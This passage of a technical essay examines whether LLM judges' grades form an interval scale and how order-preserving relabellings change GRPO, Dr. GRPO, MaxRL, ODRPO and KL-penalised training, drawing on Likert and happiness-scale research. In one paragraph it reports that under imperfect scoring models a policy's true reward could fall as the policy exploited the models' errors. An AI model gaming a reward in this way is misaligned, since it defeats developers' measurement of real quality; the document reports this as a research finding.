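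These sizes depend on the assumed normal curve as much as on the judge's grades. If quality were spread evenly between a lowest and a highest value, the range for grade 4 would be four times as wide as the range for grade 2, because it contains four times as many responses. Under the normal curve it is only 1.7 times as wide. One way to test the normal assumption is to grade a second batch of responses. If the new batch is better by half a standard deviation and the thresholds stay where they are, the shares of the five grades should change to 1.6%, 4.6%, 12.6%, 38.1% and 43.1%.

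Likert then found that he could get almost the same results without the normal curve, by scoring the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adding up each person's scores. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction*, a later examination, gives the correlation between the two sets of total scores as +.99. *A Simple and Reliable Method of Scoring the Thurstone Attitude Scales*, which Likert and two colleagues published in 1934, extended the comparison to Thurstone's own scales. The correlations were again high, except where the two methods numbered the attitudes in opposite directions, which made the correlations negative.

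A correlation of .99 does not prove that equal steps are right, because correlation depends mostly on whether high values go with high values and very little on the spacing between them. In the table above, the grades 1 to 5 also correlate at .99 with the uneven values in the last column, where the step from grade 4 to grade 5 is nearly twice the step from 2 to 3. Squaring the grades to 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 makes the top step three times the bottom one, and the correlation with the original grades is still .98.

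That was enough for Likert, who wanted to distinguish people with favourable attitudes from people with unfavourable ones, but it is not enough for GRPO. In a group with grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the plain grades give the best response three times the weight of the second best. The values from the normal curve give it five times the weight, although the two sets of four numbers correlate at .99.

### One item or a whole scale

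A Likert item is a single statement with a row of possible answers, and a Likert scale is the sum of a person's scores on many such items. Twenty items scored from 1 to 5 give totals from 20 to 100. If the steps between answers are uneven in different places on different items, some of the unevenness cancels in the sum.

A single overall grade from a judge resembles a single Likert item. It has few possible values, and there are no other items to average out any uneven spacing between them. Averaging repeated grades from the same judge reduces noise, but every repetition has the same wording and thresholds, so it is not equivalent to adding different items.

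Summing helps less when the items share a fault. For example, if most people choose the top answer on every item, the total separates good from excellent no better than one item does.

Likert's method also assumes that the more favourable a person's attitude is, the more strongly they will agree with a favourable statement. In a 2010 article subtitled "Thurstone was right!", Fritz Drasgow, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Stephen Stark argued that this assumption often fails for attitudes and personality. People tend to agree with statements close to their own position and reject those that are too extreme in either direction. Someone who accepts the church's teaching with reservations will agree with a statement that says so, while both a devout believer and an opponent of the church will reject it. Thurstone's procedure keeps such intermediate statements, but Likert's tends to discard them because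 agreement with them does not rise steadily with the total score.

The argument applies to some rubric criteria. A response can fall short of "gives the right amount of detail" by saying too little or too much, and a low grade doesn't show which. The argument is weaker for overall quality, since no response is too good for the top grade. In any case, Drasgow and colleagues' argument is about how people choose an answer, and it does not establish that the steps between grades are equal.

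### Averages and statistical tests

Likert items spread through medicine, education and psychology, and researchers kept averaging the answers. Jamieson (2004) objected in the journal *Medical Education* that the answers are only ordinal. She recommended reporting the percentage of respondents who gave each answer, and comparing groups with methods such as the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only ranks. She recommended keeping parametric tests such as analysis of variance, which work with means and standard deviations, for interval or ratio data. She pointed to two recent papers in the same journal that had ignored this advice.

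Godfrey Pell replied that Jamieson's rule might suit single items but not scales that add up many of them. Jamieson was not persuaded. Norman, in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* (2010), rejected the rule for both kinds of data, citing studies going back to the 1930s in which parametric tests gave reliable answers even when the data broke their assumptions. He also found that correlations in patients' ratings were nearly the same whether he used the scores or only their ranks.

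Jamieson and Norman were partly answering different questions. Williams, in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, separates the concerns about measurement that led Stevens to his rules from the assumptions that a statistical test needs. A test is robust, in Norman's sense, if it seldom detects a difference between two average scores when there is none. Robustness doesn't establish whether the group with the higher average also has more of the quality the scores are meant to measure, as with Lord's shirt numbers. Neither Norman's matching correlations nor Likert's can establish that either.

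Liddell and Kruschke (2018) examined that second question in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned Likert data and found 68 that analysed ordinal answers. All 68 treated the answers as interval measurements. They then showed that doing so can produce a difference where there is none, hide a real one, or reverse its direction.

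All three errors can happen even if the thresholds are equally spaced. Suppose a judge's thresholds lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale of latent quality, and two policies produce responses whose quality is normally distributed. One policy is steady, with a mean quality of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other is erratic, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Policy | Average latent quality | Average grade | Error when comparing with the steady policy |
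|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.3 | 4.29 | |
| Erratic, equally good | 4.3 | 3.85 | a false difference |
| Erratic, better | 4.6 | 4.02 | the wrong policy leads |
| Erratic, much better | 5.14 | 4.29 | a real difference disappears |

The errors arise because the grades stop at 5. The erratic policy's best responses are far better than a 5 requires but still score 5, while its bad responses score lower the worse they are. Averaging several ratings does not fix this, as Liddell and Kruschke also showed, because every rating is capped at 5.

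Their remedy is the ordered-probit model, which estimates the thresholds together with the mean and spread of the latent quality. In one example, it ranked two films in the opposite order from their average star ratings, and it fitted the ratings much better. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial for psychologists on such models. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, give the same warning about language model judges and fit a Rasch model, a related method, without assuming equally spaced thresholds.

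### Can anyone compare average happiness?

Estimating the thresholds still leaves some arbitrary choices. Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that surveys with a few ordered answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average, even if everyone uses the answers in the same way.

Bond and Lang's 2014 working paper gives an example with two groups:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
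|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| **Group B** | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A has the higher average score under any scoring that respects the order of the answers. But suppose happiness follows a normal curve in each group, with the two thresholds at 0 and 1. The shares then imply a mean of −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B, so group B is happier on average. Group A's answers are more spread out, which implies a wider curve. Since more than half of each group lies below 0, a wider curve must have a lower centre to keep the same share below 0.

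The normal curve is itself a choice of spacing. If happiness is only ordinal, replacing each value $h$ with $e^{ch}$, for some positive $c$, keeps everyone in the same order and fits the answers just as well. A group whose original values are normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ then has an average of

$$\exp\!\left(c\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\sigma^2\right)$$

The standard deviations are 1.40 for group A and 1.10 for group B. With $c = 0.5$, the averages become 1.17 and 1.09, so group A's is higher again. A wider spread raises a group's average on the new scale because that scale stretches the top. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a scale that stretches the bottom can reverse the order. A reversal is possible unless the two spreads are exactly equal.

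Bond and Lang (2018) retested nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed, and Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads in every case. One of the nine was the Easterlin paradox, that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. When happiness was assumed to follow a normal curve, its average fell slightly as national income rose, but so did its spread. Stretching the lower end of the scale enough turned the fall into a rise. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups use the answers in the same way, and rejected that every time.

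One reply, from *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019), was to rank groups by their medians instead of their means, because medians stay in the same order under every order-preserving relabelling. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) adds that the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal, so earlier estimates of mean happiness can be reinterpreted as estimates of the median. Medians therefore allow two groups to be compared, but they help less with GRPO, which is designed to raise an average. A policy trained to raise the median grade would gain nothing from improving its worst responses unless they rose above the median.

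In *How Threatening are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik replied that the reversals require people to use the answers in implausible ways. Experiments can investigate whether a spacing is implausible, and Kaiser and Lepinteur have since done so in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025). They measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers by its largest possible value. The result, $C$, is 0 if all gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale.

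For a revised version of the paper in 2026, they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the answers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions, and people first had to reproduce an uneven pattern. Among the 883 who passed the checks, the average $C$ was about 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal, and very few had a $C$ above 0.5.

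The slider task relies on people's accounts of their own answers, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared it with other methods. In one, people rated how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height. The difference in average height between people who chose neighbouring numbers showed how large each step was, and $C$ came to 0.14. The normal-curve values in the earlier table, with steps of 0.76, 0.61, 0.82 and 1.14, have a $C$ of 0.13, so that amount of unevenness is ordinary for people. There is no such result here for a language model, whose grades may bunch at different points on the scale.

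They then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Each estimate describes how one factor, such as income or unemployment, relates to reported wellbeing. If we allow any order-preserving relabelling, about 60% of the estimates can change sign. With a $C$ between 0.15 and 0.20, the share falls to about 25%. Almost none of the main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level could change sign within that range.

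Changing the spacing between steps of the scale can reverse the sign of an estimate only if the factor moves people up at some steps and down at others, because the spacing then determines which movements outweigh the others. If the factor moves people up at every step, the estimate is positive under any spacing. This condition is related to stochastic dominance.

The relative size of two effects is more fragile than their signs, because one effect can grow and the other shrink without either changing sign. If unemployment mostly moves people between the lowest answers and income mostly moves them between the highest, widening the gaps between the lowest answers makes the effect of unemployment look larger relative to that of income. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated trade-off between the two varied substantially even when the gaps were only mildly uneven. The weights that GRPO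 gives to the responses in a group are also relative sizes, so they depend on the gaps between scores in the same way.

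## Mathematical results: which relabellings of rewards change training

GRPO updates depend on the gaps between grades, but some other uses of grades depend only on their order. If relabelling the grades while preserving their order changes a method's result, the method depends on more than that order.

### When order is enough

If a policy could learn to give any response to any prompt, it would earn the highest average grade by always giving the highest-graded response. Order-preserving relabellings don't change which response that is. Davis and Recht (2025) make this point about right-or-wrong rewards in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*. They show that several popular algorithms maximize different increasing functions of the probability of a correct answer. If the model is flexible enough, these functions are all maximized when every answer is correct.

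Real training stops well short of that point. All prompts share the same parameters, the run has a limited number of steps, and a penalty usually keeps the policy near its starting point. Improving the policy on one prompt can therefore make it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that fits a policy to pairwise choices without a separate scoring model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

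Best-of-n selection, which involves no training, depends only on the order of the rewards. The policy generates $n$ responses, and a scoring model picks the one with the highest reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a scoring model that ranks every pair correctly is optimal here, because it picks the truly best response from any set of candidates.

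Rejection sampling also depends only on the order of the grades. The policy trains only on responses that reach a cut-off, such as a grade of 8, and the same responses pass if we relabel the grades and the cut-off together without changing their order. The drawback is that the method discards a 7 just as it discards a 1.

Finally, order can be enough to show that one policy is better than another. Suppose a judge grades a policy's responses from 1 to 5 before and after training:

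| Share of responses with a grade of | 2 or higher | 3 or higher | 4 or higher | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 90% | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| **After training** | 95% | 80% | 40% | 15% |

The share is higher after training at every grade. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance, and it guarantees a higher average under any order-preserving relabelling. To see why, let $u(k)$ be the new label for grade $k$ on a scale with $K$ grades. The average label is

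$$\mathbb{E}[u(r)] = u(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big(u(k) - u(k-1)\big)\Pr(r \ge k)$$

The average reward is $u(1)$ plus, for each higher grade, the increase in $u$ from the grade below times the share of responses that reach that grade or higher. These increases are all positive, so if every share rises, the average rises too. The average goes from 3.0 to 3.3 with the plain grades and from 10.2 to 12.0 with the grades squared.

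Conversely, if the trained policy has a smaller share at or above even one grade, we can enlarge the step below that grade until the average falls. Developers who publish these shares along with the average grade therefore let readers check whether an improvement depends on the spacing between grades.

### When the spacing decides

Suppose one policy always earns a 3, while another earns a 2 or a 5 equally often. The second has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. If we relabel 3 as 4, and move any grades of 4 up to 4.5 to keep the order, the first policy has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. In general, the first policy scores higher if the step from 2 to 3 is larger than the step from 3 to 5. We cannot tell which step is larger from the order of the grades alone. An affine relabelling that keeps the order cannot reverse the result.

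The same relabelling can change whether GRPO encourages or discourages a response. Suppose a judge grades a group of four responses 2, 3, 3 and 5. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so the advantages are −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61. Relabelling 3 as 4 raises the mean to 3.75 and changes the advantages to −1.61, 0.23, 0.23 and 1.15. Training now encourages the two middle responses instead of discouraging them.

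The spacing between grades affects whether an advantage is positive or negative only for responses between the best and the worst in a group, because the best always has a positive advantage and the worst a negative one. A group of two has only one gap, as with right-or-wrong rewards, so the better response gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1 on any grading scale. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that with groups of two, GRPO's reward signal amounts to pairwise comparison. Spacing matters only when a group contains at least three different grades.

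### One unit for all prompts

A policy answers many prompts, so a developer must also weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Whitfill and Slocum analyse this as a preference between whole policies. They assume that the developer can compare any two policies and that the preference is transitive and continuous. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly.

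Their fourth assumption is independence. If the developer prefers policy A to policy B, mixing each with a third policy in the same proportion must not reverse the preference. Someone who ranks policies by their median grade breaks this rule. They prefer a policy that always earns a 3 to one that earns a 5 in 40% of cases and a 1 in the rest. But if each is mixed equally with a policy that always earns a 5, the second mixture earns a 5 in 70% of cases and has the higher median.

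A developer satisfies all four conditions exactly when some reward $r(x,y)$ exists such that the preferred policy is always the one with the larger total

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Whitfill and Slocum obtain this result by adapting a theorem about choices under uncertainty. They then prove that another reward $r'$ represents the same preference exactly when

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0$$

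The constant $b(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. It adds the same amount to every policy's total, because each policy's probabilities for a prompt sum to one. The factor $a$ must be the same for every prompt. If we doubled the rewards on medical prompts alone, improvements in medical answers could outweigh larger losses on other prompts. The rewards therefore need an interval scale with one common unit, though each prompt can have its own zero.

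These theorems offer another way to find the gaps between grades. If a developer is indifferent between a policy that always earns a 3 and one that earns a 2 or a 5 equally often, then they value a 3 halfway between a 2 and a 5. The developer doesn't have to compare gaps directly, but must be able to choose between policies that involve chance.

Comparing individual responses is not enough. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm whose only data are such comparisons can always find the best available policy. The proof needs two policies and two prompts:

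1. The first policy gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second policy gives the better answer to the other.
2. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but they disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different policies.
3. Both developers supply the same comparisons, so the algorithm must return the same policy to both, and one of them gets the wrong policy.

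In their illustration, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while another scores 0.2 higher on each of two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons.

A judge that grades every prompt on the same scale also orders responses to different prompts, but this extra information still does not determine which policy is better. If policy A earns a 2 on one prompt and a 9 on another, while policy B earns a 6 and a 7, then B has the higher average, 6.5 against 5.5. Relabelling 9 as 12 preserves the order of the scores but raises A's average to 7, above B's.

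Whitfill and Slocum object to ordinary rating scales on the grounds that 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as 1 out of 5. But their own theorem requires only that one improvement of four points be worth as much as four improvements of one point, which can hold even if ratios between grades mean nothing. To obtain values with this property, they asked people how much they would pay for an improvement.

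### What GRPO's division does to the unit

Even if a judge's grades have a common unit, GRPO discards it by rescaling the rewards in every group to the same spread. If the responses to one prompt earn 4, 4, 4 and 5 and the responses to another earn 1, 1, 1 and 5, the best response has an advantage of 1.73 in both groups. Training therefore reinforces a one-point improvement as strongly as a four-point improvement.

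*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), that omits the division by the standard deviation and a separate division by response length. The best response then has an advantage of 0.75 in the first group and 3 in the second, so advantages in both groups stay in the same unit. An older method, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that RLOO's advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant that depends only on group size (4/3 for a group of four).

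Dr. GRPO is meant to remove a bias related to prompt difficulty. When a prompt is very easy or very hard, nearly all responses receive the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the prompt extra weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the standard deviation as a dial with three settings: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO does not, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

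With right-or-wrong rewards, the distortion is limited. In a group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it can favour one prompt over another by a factor of at most 1.5. In five real GRPO runs, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, among groups with some variation, the average multiplier from this division was 2.84 for prompts classed as unlearnable and 2.43 for easy ones, a difference of 17%. Grades from 1 to 10 can produce much more distortion. If seven responses get the same grade and the eighth is one point higher, the standard deviation is again 0.33. If half the responses earn a 1 and half a 10, it is 4.5, nearly 14 times as large.

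Experiments on removing the division have had modest results:

- In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with one billion parameters trained for 80 steps on school mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. Its final accuracy was 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs of Dr. GRPO, against 0.526 with standard GRPO. The gain was no larger than the difference between the two runs.
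- *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.06 for a model with eight billion parameters, on a measure of how faithfully it expresses uncertainty.

Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's grades, as GRPO does, can help when the judge's unit varies by prompt. A judge might use only grades 6 to 8 for essays but 1 to 10 for answers to medical questions, even though quality varies equally in both. Dividing would correct this by equalizing the spreads. But if the judge's unit were constant and the essays really did differ less in quality, equalizing the spreads would introduce an error. GRPO cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the grades.

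A similar problem arises when a reward is the sum of several scores for the same response. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that rescaling one score can change which of two responses has the larger advantage under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because the score with the larger spread tends to dominate the sum.

### With a penalty, gaps become odds

Many training methods, like GRPO, penalize drift from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Razin and colleagues write the objective for a prompt as the average reward minus a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

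$$\sum_{y} \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y} \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, we set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equal to a constant $c$, because the probabilities must sum to one:

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta = c$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ shows that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. For any two responses A and B, the unknown constant cancels:

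$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}$$

Training should thus shift the log-odds of choosing one response over another by the gap between their grades, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, a one-grade advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a two-grade advantage by 7.4.

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses with equal probability, and the judge grades them 2, 3 and 5. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them with probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. If we relabel the 3 as a 4, the probabilities become 4%, 26% and 71%. The ranking is the same, but the middle response is more than twice as likely. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the response graded 5 under either labelling.

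Adding a constant to all the grades for a prompt changes nothing, because the formula uses only the differences between grades. Multiplying all grades by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by 10, so rescaling grades from 1–10 to 0–1 makes the penalty relatively stronger unless the developer adjusts $\beta$. The unit of the grades must also be the same for every prompt, because all prompts share one $\beta$.

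Vojnovic and Yun show that the penalty in the original GRPO algorithm behaves essentially like the reverse divergence, which swaps the two policies. The new probabilities then follow a different function from the exponential, but they still depend on the gaps between grades. GRPO first divides these gaps by the group's standard deviation, so a given gap shifts the probabilities more when the other grades in the group are close together.

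### A method that needs a zero

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, a method for tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Ordinary training maximizes the probability $p$ of a correct answer, so raising it from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. MaxRL instead approximates the maximization of $\log p$, under which the first improvement counts about 35 times as much because it doubles the probability. To do this, the algorithm divides by the group's mean where GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

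$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With right-or-wrong rewards, the mean is the share of correct answers. Zero means no answer was correct, so it makes sense to say that one share is twice another. A judge's grades have no such zero. Suppose the judge grades two responses to a hard prompt 1 and 2, and two responses to an easy prompt 8 and 9. The MaxRL advantages are ±0.33 on the hard prompt and ±0.06 on the easy one, so the hard prompt gets 5.7 times the weight. If the judge used a scale of 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, the grades would be 0 and 1 on the hard prompt and 7 and 8 on the easy one. The advantages would then be ±1 and ±0.07, and the hard prompt would get 15 times the weight.

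This shift would not affect GRPO or Dr. GRPO, but it would affect MaxRL, which needs a ratio scale. According to the MaxRL paper, the method does not extend directly to rewards with arbitrary values.

### GRPO with three or more grades has no fixed objective

If GRPO does not maximize the average grade, perhaps it maximizes something else. With right-or-wrong rewards it does, as Davis and Recht show. For a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO's expected update is

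$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, \big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the arcsine of the square root of $p$. Raising $p$ from 1% to 11% increases this function 2.4 times as much as raising $p$ from 50% to 60%. Training only on correct answers, as in rejection sampling, comes close to maximizing $\log p$. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

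This result does not carry over to scales with three or more grades. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026), in *ODRPO*, prove that on such a scale GRPO's expected update is generally not the gradient of any function of the grade probabilities. The reasoning is that a gradient adds up to the same total along every route between two points, just as the net climb between two points on a hill is the same by every route. If two routes give different totals, the update is not a gradient.

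We can check this with groups of two responses and grades of 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the policy gradually shifts from always earning a 1 to always earning a 3. When the share of 3s is $t$, a response with a 3 is paired with a response with a 1 with probability $1-t$ and then gets an advantage of 1, so its expected advantage is $1-t$. Similarly, a response with a 1 has an expected advantage of $-t$. The difference is 1 at every stage, so the total climb is 1. For any two grades, the same calculation gives a climb equal to the better response's advantage when the two are paired.

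| Method | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 3 | Total by way of 2 | From 1 to 3 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GRPO** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **MaxRL** | 1/3 | 1/5 | 8/15 | 1/2 |
| **Dr. GRPO** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Under GRPO, the total gain along the route through grade 2 is twice the total along the direct route. Both routes start and end with the same policy, so no objective function can match both totals. Under Dr. GRPO the two totals agree, because the difference between grades 1 and 3 is the sum of the two smaller differences. Under MaxRL they differ by 1/30.

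Patel and colleagues use a general test from calculus, the curl condition. Let $F_i$ be the expected advantage of a response with grade $i$ minus that of a response with the top grade, and let $p_i$ be the probability of grade $i$. The top grade's probability is whatever remains. An objective exists exactly when, for every pair of lower grades $i$ and $j$,

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial p_j} = \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial p_i}$$

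In this example, the two sides differ by 2 for GRPO and by 1/15 for MaxRL.

Patel and colleagues found that the average violation shrinks as the group grows. For MaxRL it disappears in the limit, because the expected update approaches $\nabla\mu/\mu$, the gradient of $\log \mu$, where $\mu$ is the policy's average grade. For GRPO some violation remains, because the update approaches $\nabla\mu/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the grades. Suppose a policy raises its average grade by 0.1 while $\sigma$ is 0.5. This counts as a climb of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The policy then spreads its grades until $\sigma$ is 2 without changing the average, which adds nothing. Lowering the average by 0.1 now subtracts only $0.1/2 = 0.05$. When the policy narrows its grades again, it is back where it started, but with a net climb of 0.15.

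GRPO runs need not cycle, even though the objective is missing. On a single prompt with a large group, the expected update still points in the direction that raises the average grade, and $\sigma$ affects only its length. The problem arises when different prompts require conflicting changes to the same parameters. The rate at which GRPO trades one prompt against another then depends on the spread of the current policy's grades on each, so the trade-offs can change during training even though the developer's preferences have not.

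ODRPO, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, restores an objective. It replaces each grade with a series of yes-or-no questions: is the grade at least 2, at least 3, and so on? It computes a GRPO advantage for each question separately and adds them up. For large groups, it maximizes

$$J = \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{m=2}^{K} \Delta_m \arcsin\sqrt{P_m}$$

where $P_m$ is the probability of reaching grade level $m$ and $\Delta_m$ is the step from the level below. If one policy's grades dominate another's, its value of $J$ is higher whatever the steps. In other cases the steps still matter. For the group with grades of 2, 3, 3 and 5, the ODRPO advantages are −2.89, −0.58, −0.58 and 4.04. Relabelling 3 as 4 changes them to −4.04, 0.58, 0.58 and 2.89, so the middle responses switch from discouraged to encouraged just as they do under GRPO.

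The guarantee that an objective exists also fails for some versions of the method. One of the two weighting schemes that Patel and colleagues tested uses the group's median grade, which links the questions again. Normalizing across each batch, as they did in their experiments, has the same effect.

### Spacing also affects speed

Razin and colleagues studied how quickly training works, and found that a perfect ranking can be a poor teacher. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

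$$\left(\text{average variance of the reward under the initial policy}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of eight therefore doubles this minimum time. When likely responses all have nearly the same reward, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues show that it cannot grow quickly. For a simplified policy, they construct a scoring model that ranks every pair of responses correctly but makes training arbitrarily slow. Another scoring model ranks almost every pair incorrectly but trains the policy much faster, because it gives one very good response a much higher reward than all the others.

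They tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and treated an existing scoring model as the true reward. They trained one policy on a relabelling of the true reward that kept the order of responses but separated them less. The relabelled reward ranked every pair correctly, but after they normalized all the rewards to the same scale, its variance was only 0.11, against 0.26 for the true reward. Five other scoring models, trained on preference data, had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly. The policy trained on the relabelled reward improved more slowly on the true reward than policies trained on less accurate scoring models.

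For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate scoring models worked better than the true reward. With long enough training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under such models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Correct gaps determine which trade-offs training should make, but they do not guarantee the fastest training, because the variance affects how quickly it makes progress.

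Razin and colleagues ran this experiment with RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO's division would undo a relabelling that shrank all the gaps in a group by the same factor, but not one that shrank some gaps more than others.

### What each method needs

For each method, the table lists the relabellings that leave the result unchanged, which determine the kind of scale the method needs. GRPO works with a different unit for each prompt only because it replaces the judge's unit with the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards.

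| Method | What it uses | Relabellings that change nothing | Scale needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n selection** | the highest grade | any order-preserving relabelling, even a different one for each prompt | ordinal within each prompt |
| **Rejection sampling** | whether a grade reaches the cut-off | any order-preserving relabelling of the grades and the cut-off together | ordinal across prompts |
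| **GRPO with groups of two** | which response is better | any order-preserving relabelling, even a different one for each prompt | ordinal within each prompt |
| **GOPO** | ranks in the group | any order-preserving relabelling, even a different one for each prompt | ordinal within each prompt, with weights chosen by the designer |
| **GRPO with larger groups** | distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation | any affine relabelling, even a different one for each prompt | interval within each prompt |
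| **Dr. GRPO and RLOO** | distance from the mean | a separate constant for each prompt; one common factor, if the learning rate and any penalty change to match | interval with a common unit |
| **Best policy under a KL penalty** | gaps divided by $\beta$ | a separate constant for each prompt; one common factor, if $\beta$ changes to match | interval with a common unit |
| **ODRPO without batch normalization** | shares above each grade, weighted by the steps | a separate constant for each prompt; one common factor, if the learning rate and any penalty change to match | interval with a common unit, unless the designer fixes the steps |
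| **MaxRL** | distance from the mean, divided by the mean | multiplication by a positive factor, even a different one for each prompt | ratio within each prompt |

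## Tests of judges: do their grades behave like an interval scale?

GRPO with groups of three or more relies on the relative sizes of the gaps between grades, and Dr. GRPO also requires those gaps to have the same unit on every prompt. Several kinds of test provide evidence on whether judges' grades meet these requirements. Most researchers ran them to find out whether judges are reliable, so they often measured something slightly different.

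| Test | What an interval scale allows | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the judge's ranking with people's | the same order | wrong order |
| Compare the judge's average or pass rate with people's | a different zero and unit | a different zero or unit, which GRPO ignores |
| Grade the same responses on a new number range | a different zero and unit, but the same ratios between gaps | uneven spacing, unless noise or rounding explains it |
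| Estimate the thresholds between grades | evenly spaced thresholds, if the statistical model is right | uneven spacing |
| Grade the same response again | random variation, as with a shaky thermometer | noise |

### Changing the number range

If a judge's grade is an estimate of quality written as a number between the two ends of a range, changing the range should matter no more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A response that gets 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 should get 8 on a scale from 0 to 10.

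Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, tested this with thirteen ranges. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded 2,284 of its own answers to questions from six benchmarks. The prompt asked for a single number that reflected correctness, completeness and quality, and only the two ends of the range changed. Some ranges were familiar, such as 0 to 100, and others deliberately odd, such as 0.74 to 1.48. The researchers then converted every grade to a common scale:

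$$s = 100 \times \frac{\text{grade} - \text{lowest possible grade}}{\text{highest possible grade} - \text{lowest possible grade}}$$

Compared with grades given on the range from 0 to 5, 14.2% of the converted grades moved by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. Grades moved more often when quality was a matter of judgement. In an extended comparison with two more benchmarks, 20.7% of grades moved by more than 10 points on a writing benchmark, compared with 7.3% on mathematics problems.

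Rounding explains some of this. If a judge uses only whole numbers from 0 to 5, its converted grades are 20 points apart, so rounding can move a grade by up to 10 points. It cannot move a grade further if the other range is 0 to 10, 0 to 50, 0 to 100 or 0 to 1,000 and the judge rounds to whole numbers there too. But on each of those four ranges, between 9.6% and 10.7% of the grades moved by more than 10 points. Rounding can move grades further on the odd ranges. On a scale from 0.3 to 0.7, a judge that rounds to one decimal place has only five possible grades, 25 converted points apart.

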